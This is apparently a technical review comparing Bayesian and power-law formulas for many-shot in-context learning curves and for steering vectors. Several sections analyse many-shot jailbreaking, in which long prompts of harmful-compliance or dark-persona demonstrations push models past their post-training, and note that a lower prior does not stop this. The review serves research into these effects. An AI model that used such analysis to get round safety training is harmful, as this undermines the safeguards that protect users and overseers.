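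Both laws can therefore represent a model that learns more slowly than an ideal Bayesian. K weakens every demonstration equally, while N^(−α) makes each further demonstration add less than the one before.

To compare them, keep the prior log-odds at −4 and give the undiscounted law P⁺ = 0.99, P⁻ = 0.01 and K = 0.054, again invented values. Each demonstration then adds 0.25, and belief reaches one half at N = 16, as in the worked example. After four demonstrations, belief is 0.05 without the discount and 0.12 with it. After 36, it is 0.99 without and 0.88 with. The discounted learner starts faster and finishes more slowly, so measurements on both sides of the crossover are needed to tell the two laws apart. (How well each fits real learning curves is a matter for the many-shot experiments.)

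Arora and colleagues also test a plain logistic curve in log N as a rival to their own law. They chose it because it levels off at both ends, without any Bayesian argument. Apart from its floor and ceiling, its log-odds grow with log N, as a power-law loss implies.

### One pair of probabilities, two roles

In Arora and colleagues' law, P⁺ and P⁻ determine both how fast belief grows and how far the answer probability can move. This exposes a tension in Bigelow and colleagues' theory, which equates the answer probability with the belief. The two can be equal only if the complement never gives the matching answer, but then a single demonstration would rule out the complement, and belief would jump to 1 at N = 1.

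Suppose instead that each demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds because speakers slip, with K = 1. The slip rate must then be 0.27, so the probability of a matching answer could never rise above 0.73. A model that learns over dozens of demonstrations and reaches nearly 100% needs something beyond Bayes' rule to slow its learning. Arora and colleagues use K for this, while Bigelow and colleagues use γ together with α, so γ combines the strength of each demonstration with how efficiently the model uses it.

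Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, relax the assumption about answer probabilities and keep the discount. Their formula is

p = p₀ + (q − p₀) · σ(b + γN^(1−α))

where p₀ is the accuracy before the transition and q the accuracy after it. They use it for a task in which Llama 3.1 8B reads a random walk between words on a hidden graph and predicts the next word. They also tie b to the complexity of the graph, so that a model needs more evidence to accept a graph that takes more bits to describe. The floor and ceiling are worth having for personas too, since they would let a model reach full belief in a persona that gives the matching answer only 90% of the time.

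### Where diminishing returns could come from

Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret α as the effect of correlated observations, a natural idea because a second statement about manipulating people adds less information than the first. But under the usual correction for correlation, if every pair of observations has correlation r, then N observations are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.05, 64 observations are equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the equivalent number never exceeds 20 however many are added. Under γN^(1−α), the evidence grows without limit, so correlation could explain the formula only if it faded with distance in the prompt.

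Averaging over prompts can produce the same bend even when, within each prompt, later demonstrations add as much evidence as earlier ones. Arora and colleagues' proof assumes that all the demonstrations in a prompt are identical, but real persona statements vary, so some prompts will be more informative than others. Suppose every prompt starts at log-odds of −4, half the prompts gain 0.5 per demonstration, and the other half gain 0.1. When the beliefs are averaged and converted back to log-odds, the first eight demonstrations appear to add 3.0 and the next eight only 1.1, although each prompt's log-odds rise in a straight line.

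Bigelow and colleagues fit their formula to averages across prompts, so some of the α they estimate may come from differences between prompts, in addition to any that comes from the mixture of personas inside c'. Fitting each prompt separately would remove the effect of averaging.

We can see more directly how a model weighs old evidence by adding new evidence and measuring how much its prediction changes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*, testing nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. A written record of 64 tosses influenced the models only as much as 20 to 53 new tosses would, whereas an ideal observer would give old and new tosses equal weight.

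In the worked example, the imbalance is reversed, with early demonstrations counting more than later ones. The first 64 demonstrations add 8 to the log-odds, or 0.125 each, and the next 16 add 0.94, or 0.059 each. The results of Li and colleagues don't refute the formula, because estimating a coin's bias is a different task from identifying a persona, but they are a reason to be cautious about reading it as a claim that models pay less attention to later demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues multiply the whole log-likelihood by N^(−α), which could equally mean that every demonstration, old or new, loses weight as the prompt grows. When all the demonstrations agree, both readings give the same total, γN^(1−α), so the learning curve can't distinguish them.

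## How well the formulas fit many-shot learning curves

The usual standard of comparison for many-shot learning curves is a power law that does not involve belief. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues gave models prompts with up to a few hundred demonstrations of an unwanted behaviour and measured the loss on one more answer of the same kind. With N demonstrations, the loss was roughly L(∞) + A/N^α, the law that Bigelow and colleagues used to justify their discount. On a log-log plot, this law gives a straight line with slope −α if the floor L(∞) is zero, and a curve that levels off if the floor is positive.

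One test gave the psychopathy questions to Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 demonstrations were enough for these models to adopt the persona's answers, and each curve became straight once the prompt was long enough. Anil and colleagues saw similar lines on six harmless tasks, including trivia and commonsense questions. Within one family of models, the larger ones often had steeper lines, meaning they learned faster from the same demonstrations.

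A pure power law must fail in short prompts because it makes the loss infinite at N = 0. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried a bounded version, L(∞) + A(1 + N/N_c)^(−α), which flattens when N is well below the constant N_c. This version fit the psychopathy curves well even at small N, though they note that its extra parameter may partly explain the good fit.

They also showed how a power law could arise without any weighing of hypotheses. In their toy model, one attention head averages a vector from each demonstration, and the rest of the network computes its answer from that average. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the average differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√N. Deviations in opposite directions cancel to first order, so the remaining effect on the expected answer probability is proportional to 1/N. The loss therefore approaches its floor as a power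 law with an exponent of 1. The derivation of the belief dynamics model fails at α = 1 because γ = A/(1 − α) becomes infinite. Summing A/n instead gives about A·log N, so the log-odds would grow with the logarithm of N.

Arora and colleagues argue that the toy model can't capture the real mechanism because real curves level off at both ends. That conclusion seems premature, since the derivation is an approximation for large N and doesn't apply to the first few demonstrations.

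### Four formulas on synthetic data

Arora and colleagues compared their undiscounted Bayesian law with the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve in log N. Following Xie and colleagues, they trained small GPT-2-style networks on synthetic text drawn in equal shares from five hidden Markov models. Each demonstration was a sequence of 3 to 10 tokens from one of these models, and they recorded the probability of the correct last token. Networks with one or two layers showed no in-context learning, so the averages cover networks with 3 to 16 layers.

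Their error measure is the root-mean-square error divided by the average probability, so an error of 0.03 means the formula typically misses by 3% of that average. They also fitted the laws after supervised fine-tuning on text from one of the five sources, and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred text more probable relative to rejected text.

| Law | Parameters | Whole curve | Forecast from first 5% | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
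|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.0704 | 0.0852 |
| Power | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.0695 | 0.0847 |
| Bounded power | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.0687 | 0.0839 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.0684 | 0.0834 |

The four laws fit the whole curve almost equally well, with the Bayesian law slightly worse than the others. But when given only the first 5% of the points, the Bayesian law predicted the rest with an error about a fifth smaller than the power law's.

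This lead disappeared with more data. Averaged over the network sizes, the power law was slightly ahead when the laws used the first 10% of each curve (0.042 against 0.044). With 20% or more, all four laws were within 0.002 of one another.

The Bayesian law's lead in forecasting also depends on a simplification that Bayes' rule does not require. The original law has 31 parameters for five tasks, because each task assigns a separate probability to the demonstrations of every other task. Arora and colleagues reduced the number by having each task assign the same probability to all demonstrations from other tasks. Without this simplification, the law fitted whole curves very well (0.0269) but made the worst forecasts, with an error of 0.182. A different way of sharing parameters gave a forecast error of 0.0603, about level with the power law. The forecasts therefore support a compact Bayesian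 formula, but its accuracy may be due largely to having few parameters.

A better argument for the Bayesian law is that its parameters have meanings one can check. The networks had seen the five sources equally often in training, so their priors should be equal, and the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. The constants of a power law correspond to nothing in the training data, so they can't be checked this way.

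### Models from 1 to 405 billion parameters

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven chat models from the Gemma and Llama families, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 405B. They used two reasoning tests, the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism questions, and a set of harmful requests with compliant replies. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts that filled a context window of 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens. They discarded the last tenth of every curve because many models got worse near the end of their window.

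The average error was 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. The logistic curve's advantage over the Bayesian law was statistically significant, but the Bayesian law's advantage over the two power laws was not.

The Bayesian law's small advantage comes from a single case, Gemma 7B on the harmful requests, where its error was 0.42 and the power law's was 0.63. Without that case, both power laws fit as well as the Bayesian law or slightly better. The harmful requests dominate the averages because the error measure divides by the average probability, and compliant replies often stayed improbable. On Gemma 2B, every law had an error of about 1.2 on these requests, so none described the data usefully.

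Errors are much smaller on the persona questions, which are also closer to what the belief dynamics model is meant to explain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Bigelow and colleagues' main experiments, the average error over the three personas was 0.013 for the bounded power law and the logistic curve, 0.016 for the power law and 0.019 for the Bayesian law. For the 405B model, the Bayesian law was close to the best two (0.011 against 0.010), while the power law was clearly worse at 0.017. The successful formulas level off at both ends, but only one of them comes from Bayes' rule.

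The two Bayesian accounts still partly agree in their fitted parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues' efficiency coefficient K was 0.026 for narcissism, compared with 0.064 for psychopathy and 0.067 for Machiavellianism. Bigelow and colleagues, who fitted a different formula to the same model, also found that narcissism needed more demonstrations than the other personas. They suggest that the narcissism demonstrations provide weaker evidence.

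### Post-training as a change of prior

Post-training could suppress a behaviour by lowering the weight the model gives it before any demonstrations, or by damaging the model's ability to produce it. In Arora and colleagues' law, the first would lower the prior ρ, and the second would lower P⁺, the probability of a correct answer under the task. Demonstrations can overcome a low prior but can't make up for a P⁺ close to zero.

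On the synthetic networks, small amounts of supervised fine-tuning changed mainly the prior. Past a certain amount of training, the prior jumped to the favoured source, and larger networks needed more training before this happened. Heavier training also changed the probabilities under the other four sources. DPO changed the probabilities under all five, and even lowered them for the favoured one, a known failing of the method. The formulas became less accurate as training went on: between the lightest and the heaviest fine-tuning, a hundredfold increase, the average error of every law rose from about 0.03 to 0.11. (Some of this may come from the error measure, since the average probability it divides by falls when training suppresses a task.)

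As a realistic case, Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base with the post-trained Instruct version. Post-training had lowered the priors for the three dark personas and for compliance with harmful requests, but given enough demonstrations, the fitted belief in these behaviours still rose close to 1. They conclude that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

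The fitted parameters don't support the claim that the Base and Instruct models differ only in their priors. If they did, P⁺ and K would be about the same in both models. For the persona questions, P⁺ was between 0.53 and 0.63 in the Base model and at least 0.98 in the Instruct model, while K fell by more than half. For harmful requests, P⁺ fell from 0.85 in the Base model to 0.39 in the Instruct model. The Base model's performance deteriorated in long prompts, which may have distorted its fit. K is also hard to interpret alone, because the speed of learning depends on K·log(P⁺/P⁻), so a larger log(P⁺/P⁻) can offset a lower K. The comparison does show that a lower prior did not prevent many-shot learning.

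Anil and colleagues reached a similar result with a formula that has no prior. During both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the lines on their plots moved up, so the behaviour became less probable at every prompt length, but the lines did not become less steep. Training aimed specifically at many-shot prompts also had little effect on the slope.

The amount of protection this gives depends on which formula is right. Suppose post-training lowers the prior log-odds from −4 to −6. If each demonstration adds 0.25, as in the earlier example without a discount, the crossover point moves from 16 demonstrations to 24. In the worked example of the belief dynamics model, where log-odds = √N − 4, it moves from 16 to 36. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, doubling A quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given loss.

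### Newer models and longer prompts

All the persona curves above come from models released in 2024 or earlier. The largest model Bigelow and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 70B, began to match a persona after a few demonstrations, much sooner than the 8B model did. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that larger models learn faster in context.

Many-shot tests of newer models mostly use other tasks, and the gains are often small. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested models on classifying tabular data. From 8 to 512 demonstrations, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by about 4.7% and o3-mini's by only 1.8%, declining after 64 demonstrations. The paper's own model, trained specifically for such prompts, gained over 15% and was still improving at 1,024 demonstrations.

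Drops in accuracy are a problem for all the formulas, which can only rise when every demonstration supports the same answer. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* reports an extreme case. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B was far ahead of the other models with 4 demonstrations and behind all of them with 128. The decline appeared however the researchers chose the demonstrations. An ideal learner would never lose accuracy by reading more correct examples, so a theory of real models needs to explain how long prompts cause errors. A law by Montgomery and colleagues does this in part. According to the survey *Context Scaling* (2026), it multiplies a levelling-off power law in prompt length by a similar one in training compute, then applies a penalty when the prompt exceeds the model's context window.

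Power laws also appear outside language. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits one to the errors of video models. In one of its tests, each doubling of the examples reduced the error by 5.9%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.09. At that rate, halving the error would take about 2,700 times as many examples. On the persona questions, the loss can fall by several orders of magnitude within 128 demonstrations. A power law can describe the shape of both curves, but the same mechanism probably doesn't produce them.

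The belief dynamics formula has also been tested on the hidden-graph task of Kowalyshyn and colleagues, in which prompts interleaved random walks on a grid and a ring. As the share of ring walks rose, the model needed a longer prompt before it inferred the grid. A version of the formula with a separate rate of learning for each graph fitted the data clearly better than a simpler version with a single shared curve, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The result shows that the formula can be extended to another task, but both versions use the same sigmoid, so a different S-curve might have fitted just as well.

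### How the formulas differ in the tail

The formulas make similar predictions around the crossover point and very different ones far beyond it, where the model is almost certain of the answer. In the belief dynamics model, the loss is log(1 + e^(−log-odds)). Once the log-odds are well above zero, this is approximately

loss ≈ exp(−b − γN^(1−α))

Mathematicians call this a stretched exponential. It falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential such as e^(−N), but eventually faster than any power of N.

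The table below shows the difference by comparing the worked example with a power law chosen to match it at N = 16 and N = 64, and with Arora and colleagues' law for P⁺ = 0.99 and a log-odds increase of 0.25 per demonstration.

| Demonstrations (N) | Belief dynamics model | Power law | Undiscounted Bayesian law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 36 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.017 |
| 64 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
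| 144 | 0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.010 |
| 256 | 0.000006 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |

The undiscounted law soon reaches its floor of −log 0.99, or 0.010, because even a model that assigns the task probability 1 gives the right answer only 99% of the time. The belief dynamics model has no floor. The power law needs an exponent of 2.6 to pass through the two chosen points, which is far above the range of 0 to 1 assumed for the discount.

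On logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line, while the belief dynamics curve, a stretched exponential, steepens from a slope of about −4 at N = 64 to −6 at N = 144. Anil and colleagues report straight lines for the psychopathy questions on a plot whose loss axis extends down to 0.0001, which is evidence against the stretched exponential. The evidence is limited because they fitted only power laws and their variants, and a gentle bend is easy to miss on such a plot.

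Fits to probabilities can hardly distinguish the belief dynamics model from the power law. At N = 144, the belief dynamics model in the example gives the matching answer a probability of 0.9997 and the power law gives it 0.9978, a difference of 0.0019, whereas the errors of Arora and colleagues' four laws on Llama 3.1 8B's persona answers were 1.3 to 1.9% of the average probability. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities, Bigelow and colleagues' main measure of success, is just as insensitive to the tail of the curve.

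Studies of other learning curves have also found that different formulas fit almost equally well. In *EdgeBench* (2026), researchers at ByteDance had five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, work on 134 long tasks for at least 12 hours each and tracked their scores over time. A curve that approaches its ceiling as a power of time was off from the average scores by 0.390 points out of 100, and one that approaches it as a stretched exponential was off by 0.404. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to benchmark scores during reinforcement learning. Both matched the data used for fitting well and diverged only beyond it, and which one forecast better depended on the training run and the benchmark.

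A power law in an averaged learning curve is compatible with ideal Bayesian learning in every prompt. The *EdgeBench* curves are smooth only when averaged over many tasks, and the persona curves are averages over many prompts. Suppose the loss within each prompt eventually falls as e^(−sN), as it does for an ideal learner without a floor, and the rate s varies between prompts. At large N, the slowest-learning prompts then contribute most of the average loss. If s follows a gamma distribution, a common distribution over positive numbers, the average is exactly proportional to (1 + N/N_c)^(−α), the bounded power law.

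The results also depend on whether one averages losses, as Anil and colleagues did, or probabilities, as Bigelow and colleagues did. If the model is practically certain of the matching answer in 99 prompts out of 100 and gives it a probability of 0.01 in the other, the average probability is 0.99, which corresponds to a loss of 0.010, but the average loss is 0.046. Two researchers with the same data could thus report tails that differ by a factor of more than four.

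To tell the formulas apart, one would record the loss separately for each prompt and keep adding demonstrations well past the crossover point. If the crossover is at 16, as in the example, the predicted losses at N = 128 are 0.0007 for the belief dynamics model and 0.0029 for the power law. That fourfold gap is measurable if any floor in the loss is below about 0.001. With a floor of 0.01, the totals would be 0.0107 and 0.0129, and a small change in the fitted floor could hide the difference. Extending the prompts to 256 demonstrations would help only if the floor were low.

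Models that learn faster would make the test easier. With b = −2 instead of −4, the crossover comes after 4 demonstrations. A power law that equals the belief dynamics model at N = 4 and N = 16 then predicts a loss of 0.01 at N = 128, where the belief dynamics model predicts 0.0001. Llama 3.1 70B, which matches a persona after a few demonstrations, is therefore better suited to this test than the 8B model.

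## Steering vectors as a change in the prior

The learning curves above start from prior log-odds, b, that stay fixed while demonstrations accumulate. According to Bigelow and colleagues, a steering vector moves this starting point. Their full belief dynamics model is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering magnitude and a is a constant that measures how strongly the vector acts on the persona. Without steering, m = 0 and the formula reduces to the learning curve.

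### Why the shift should be constant

The derivation starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Bigelow and colleagues use a strong version of it, in which an activation v is a weighted sum of concept directions:

v = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + …

Here β₁ is the amount of concept 1 in the activation. They also assume that any two directions are nearly at right angles, so their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is close to zero.

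Next, they assume that a logistic classifier can read the model's belief in a concept from the activation. Such a classifier takes the dot product of the activation with a list of weights w and adds a constant k:

log-odds = w·v + k

Steering replaces v with v + m·d, so the log-odds become

w·(v + m·d) + k = (w·v + k) + m·(w·d)

The expression in brackets on the right is the log-odds without steering. The extra term doesn't contain v, so it is the same for every prompt. If we write a for w·d, the extra term is a·m.

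The steering vector in the earlier example was d = (2, −1). If w = (0.8, −0.4) and k = 0, steering with m = 0.5 moves the activation (0, 4) to (1, 3.5) and raises its log-odds from −1.6 to −0.6. It moves (3, 1) to (4, 0.5) and raises the log-odds from 2.0 to 3.0. Both log-odds rise by exactly 1.0, but the probability rises from 0.17 to 0.35 for the first activation and only from 0.88 to 0.95 for the second.

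The linear readout alone makes the shift the same for every prompt. The other assumptions do different work. If w points in the same direction as d, then a is positive and the vector has as much effect as its length allows. If the concept directions are nearly orthogonal, adding the psychopathy direction leaves the model's belief in other concepts alone. (The main text of the paper sets a to the squared length of d and the appendix to half of that. The difference has no effect on the tests, because the researchers fit a to the data.)

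The derivation describes behaviour only if the model's own answer depends on the activation through w·v. Decoding belief with a classifier at layer 12 does not establish this, because the 20 later layers may decode belief differently.

### Prior or evidence

Bigelow and colleagues call the shift a change of prior because, like the prior in Bayes' rule, it doesn't depend on the input. For example, a happiness vector should make a model's output happier even when nothing in the input calls for it.

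The arithmetic alone doesn't justify calling steering a change in the prior. If a·m = 2, steering multiplies the odds by 7.4. The posterior odds are the same whether the prior odds rose from 1:55 to 1:7.4 or the model received one extra piece of evidence with a Bayes factor of 7.4.

Calling steering a change in the prior is informative only if it predicts how steering affects the weight of the demonstrations. In the worked example, the log-odds are √N − 4. The table shows how much steering adds to these log-odds if it changes the prior, if it acts like four more demonstrations, and if it makes every demonstration count 25% more.

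| Demonstrations (N) | Change of prior | Four extra demonstrations | Each demonstration counts 25% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |

Four extra demonstrations lose their effect in long prompts because the discount applies to them too. A constant shift would therefore rule out the idea that a steering vector is a compressed set of demonstrations, at least of the discounted kind. It would not rule out evidence of some other kind, such as an instruction that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds however many demonstrations follow. "Prior" can then mean little more than a term that is independent of the demonstrations. (Experiments that combine vectors with demonstrations test whether this independence holds.)

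The token positions that receive the vector could also matter. Panickssery and colleagues added it only after the user's prompt. Adding it throughout the prompt would also change the activations at the demonstrations, and might change how much the model learns from them.

### The response to magnitude

If steering adds a·m to the log-odds, the probability of the matching answer should follow an S-curve in m. Bigelow and colleagues found this curve in Llama 3.1 8B for m between −3 and 3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two nihilism personas. Between −1 and 1, the probability changed almost linearly with m. Steering made little difference after long prompts because the model already gave the matching answer nearly every time.

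The formula fails outside these ranges. At large positive m, it predicts near-certainty, but the measured probability drifts to 0.5. The researchers tested 33 magnitudes from −10 to 10 and fitted the formula to 29 of them. They attribute the failure to steering pushing activations outside the region where belief is linear, or perhaps outside the region where it is defined.

Narcissism needed the most demonstrations of any persona, responded least to small steering magnitudes, and required a larger magnitude to break the model's behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a weak signal explains all three facts. This is plausible because contrastive activation addition builds the vector from examples of the persona, and examples that barely distinguish a narcissist from anyone else will produce both a weak vector and weak demonstrations. But then the strength of the "prior" shift depends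 on the same likelihoods as the evidence does.

The effect also depends heavily on the layer. The researchers tried every second layer with m = −1, 0 and 1, and steering worked best at layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 14 in Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Typically, only one or a few layers had a clear effect. The linear representation hypothesis doesn't explain why, since it doesn't predict which layers should represent a concept linearly.

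Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct, a small model from Microsoft. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model might represent belief non-linearly, that their way of constructing vectors might be inadequate, or that the model might not represent the concept. Together, these explanations make the theory hard to refute by showing that a steering vector fails. A probe that accurately decoded the persona from phi-4-mini's activations would at least rule out the last explanation.

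### Steering as a reweighting of tokens

An S-curve in m can also arise without any belief. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive one from how a steering vector changes individual token probabilities.

They analyse a simplified model in which each context has its own activation and a single matrix converts that activation into token scores. The vocabulary divides into concepts, such as lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters, and a token is more probable after a context that belongs to its own concept. They assume that training has taught the model these probabilities perfectly. For each token z, they define

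M(z) = (average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept) − (average log-probability of z after contexts without it)

Because the scores are linear in the activation, adding m times the difference between two average activations adds m times the difference between the corresponding average scores. This equals m·M(z) up to a constant that the softmax cancels. The steered probability of a token is its old probability multiplied by exp(m·M(z)), then normalized over all tokens.

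Suppose a model can continue a sentence with "joyful", "happy" or "the", with probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. Their values of M for the concept of joy are 2, 1 and 0.

| Magnitude (m) | "joyful" | "happy" | "the" | Joy words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

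The combined probability of the joy words follows an S-curve. The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, because "joyful" eventually gains probability at its expense. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and this average rises with m. The tokens with the highest M therefore rise throughout, while those with the lowest M fall throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that all the others rise to a single peak and then decline, and that tokens of the target concept peak later than the rest.

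Tests of these predictions covered eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and twelve concepts, such as joy, evil, lying and medicine. The rise and fall in the probability of single tokens appeared across models and concepts, most clearly with steering at middle or late layers. At m = 200, the most probable tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

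The S-curve prediction had more exceptions. To measure how often a concept appeared, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each prompt and had Gemma 3 12B judge each one. The prediction was "more often true than false", with cleaner curves for joy than for lying and erratic curves in early layers. Some exceptions came from the judge's errors. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early and then dipped, because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction removed much of the false rise.

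For a choice between Yes and No, the reweighting formula gives

log-odds after steering = log-odds before + m·(M(Yes) − M(No))

which has the same form as the belief account, with a = M(Yes) − M(No). An S-curve in m is therefore no evidence for one account over the other.

The persona questions provide some evidence that steering changes the model's belief in the persona, because Yes is the matching answer to only half of them. In the simplified model, M(Yes) and M(No) are the same for every question, so a vector that favours Yes helps on one half and hurts on the other. If all the questions start at about the same log-odds, such a vector could move the average probability of the matching answer closer to one half, but never past it. In the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, positive steering does move it past one half, since the model reaches the crossover point with fewer demonstrations.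 The vector must be raising Yes on some questions and No on others, depending on what the persona would say, which a change of belief explains easily and a fixed reweighting of tokens does not.

The token account seems to apply most literally at the final layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering the final layer with large m generally favors the tokens with the most extreme values of M, but steering intermediate layers does not. Later layers can still combine a vector added at an intermediate layer with the content of the question.

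Their work also gives the best explanation for the collapse to chance. In a real transformer, each later layer rescales its input to a standard size, so what these layers add stays bounded while m·d keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, when the vector is added at every position, the scores approach a limit that depends on the vector and not on the prompt. If a model gives Yes the same probability q on every question, the matching answer gets q on half the questions and 1 − q on the other half, which averages to exactly 0.5 whatever q is. The drift to 0.5 in the persona experiments could thus come from a model that gives Yes a probability near 1 every time.

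Free text may not collapse in the same way, because the words closest to a joy vector are joy words, and the judge was instructed to count any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence.

### What steering costs

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had derived an S-shaped response almost two years before the belief dynamics model. They score a desired answer as +1 and an undesired one as −1, so the average score B lies between −1 and 1. If the vectors' combined effect on the last layer separates desired from undesired answers by a margin Δ, then

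B ≥ tanh(Δλm + arctanh(B₀))

where B₀ is the score without steering and λ converts the magnitude into a change in the last layer. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a rescaled sigmoid. In terms of probabilities, the theorem is equivalent to

log-odds after steering ≥ log-odds before + 2Δλm

This is the same linear shift, stated as a guaranteed minimum. Like the token account, it follows from the geometry of the last layer and does not involve beliefs or priors.

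Wolf and colleagues also bound the damage to unrelated tasks. They assume that a vector for harmlessness adds roughly random noise to the scores of the candidate answers to, for example, a chemistry question. The odds of a correct answer are then, with high probability, at most the original odds divided by A(1 + Cm²), where A and C are positive constants. The damage grows with the square of m near zero, while the benefit grows in proportion to m.

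In an invented example with 2Δλ = 2, A = 1 and C = 1, an unsteered model gives the desired answer with probability 0.25 and answers factual questions correctly with probability 0.80. At m = 0.5, the probability of the desired answer is at least 0.47 and that of a correct answer is at most 0.76. These bounds become 0.71 and 0.67 at m = 1, and 0.99 and 0.29 at m = 3. Wolf and colleagues found both patterns when they steered a pretrained model towards harmless and non-racist answers, and a chat model towards the opposite, then measured knowledge and coding ability. The token account also predicts that loss rises quadratically with steering strength near zero. On a million tokens of web text, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that average loss was lowest without steering and rose in both directions.

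Steering can change which answer a model prefers and also reduce its ability to answer, and both effects change the probability of a matching answer. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates them using two opposite answers to the same question. The log of the ratio of the answers' probabilities measures preference, and the sum of the probabilities measures utility, the ability to give a valid answer. If steering leaves Yes with a probability of 0.0009 and No with 0.0001, the model still prefers Yes by 9 to 1, but it will almost always produce something else.

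Xu and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B and steered the same layers as Bigelow and colleagues had. Preference log-odds first changed linearly with m, then bent, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0. They describe preference with the formula

log-odds = (a·m + h)·D(m) + k

where h is the contribution of the unsteered activation, k is a constant, and D(m) is a number between 0 and 1 that they call validity. They assume that activations for ordinary text lie close to a low-dimensional surface, and that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further steering moves it from that surface. The form they chose is

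D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−q)

with separate values of m₀, L and q for positive and negative magnitudes. As long as D stays close to 1, the formula is the straight line of the belief account.

Once D falls, steering no longer acts only on the prior. D multiplies h as well as a·m, so the prompt's contribution to the log-odds through h shrinks along with the vector's effect. At D = 0.5, evidence from the demonstrations would count half as much as before. If Xu and colleagues are right, steering is accurately described as a change of prior only at small magnitudes.

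Their formula explains more than 95% of the variance in preference in most settings. But it has nine adjustable constants, compared with two for the straight line, and they estimate D from the same curves it is meant to explain. The fits show that one smooth formula can cover both the linear region and the breakdown. Directly measuring how far steered activations lie from ordinary ones would test the surface better.

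On the psychopathy questions, a vector made by subtracting average activations, as in contrastive activation addition, raised accuracy only from 50% to 53% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen. Vectors that Xu and colleagues trained by optimisation reached between 88% and 99%. The difference between two averages can evidently be a poor estimate of the direction that controls the answer. A small fitted value of *a* may therefore reflect a poor vector rather than a belief that is hard to move.

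They found the same three-stage curves when they changed the weights instead of adding a vector, for instance with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by adding a small matrix to its weights. LoRA's effect on an activation depends on that activation, so it varies between prompts. Any smooth response is approximately linear in m when m is small enough, even if its slope differs between prompts. On the change-in-prior account, the slope is also the same for every prompt.

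### Whether every input shifts by the same amount

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the shift separately for each question. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 question sets from the collection that also supplied the persona questions. For each set, Braun built a steering vector from 250 questions, then recorded how much it changed the difference between the two answers' scores on each of 500 new questions. This change equals the shift in log-odds, so under the prior account it should be a·m for every question.

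Steering moved the answer the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across question sets. In the six sets that responded best, the average shift in log-odds was between 2.1 and 3.2. Even in those sets, steering moved the answer the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions, depending on how Braun prompted the model when building the vector.

No value of a can reproduce this. With a linear readout, the shift is the same for every question, m·(w·d), so the share that moves the wrong way is either 0% or 100%. The variation is also large, since if the shifts within a set are normally distributed and a third of them are negative, their standard deviation is 2.3 times their average.

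Part of the variation comes from the answer tokens. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that models' preferences for particular answers, such as A over B or Yes over No, partly explain unreliable steering, even with balanced training data. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the matching answer and 1.5 to the log-odds of Yes. Questions whose matching answer is Yes then gain 2.5, and those whose matching answer is No lose 0.5. In a balanced set, half the questions move the wrong way even though the vector carries information about the persona. Real vectors may often combine a change in belief with a reweighting of tokens like the one Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe.

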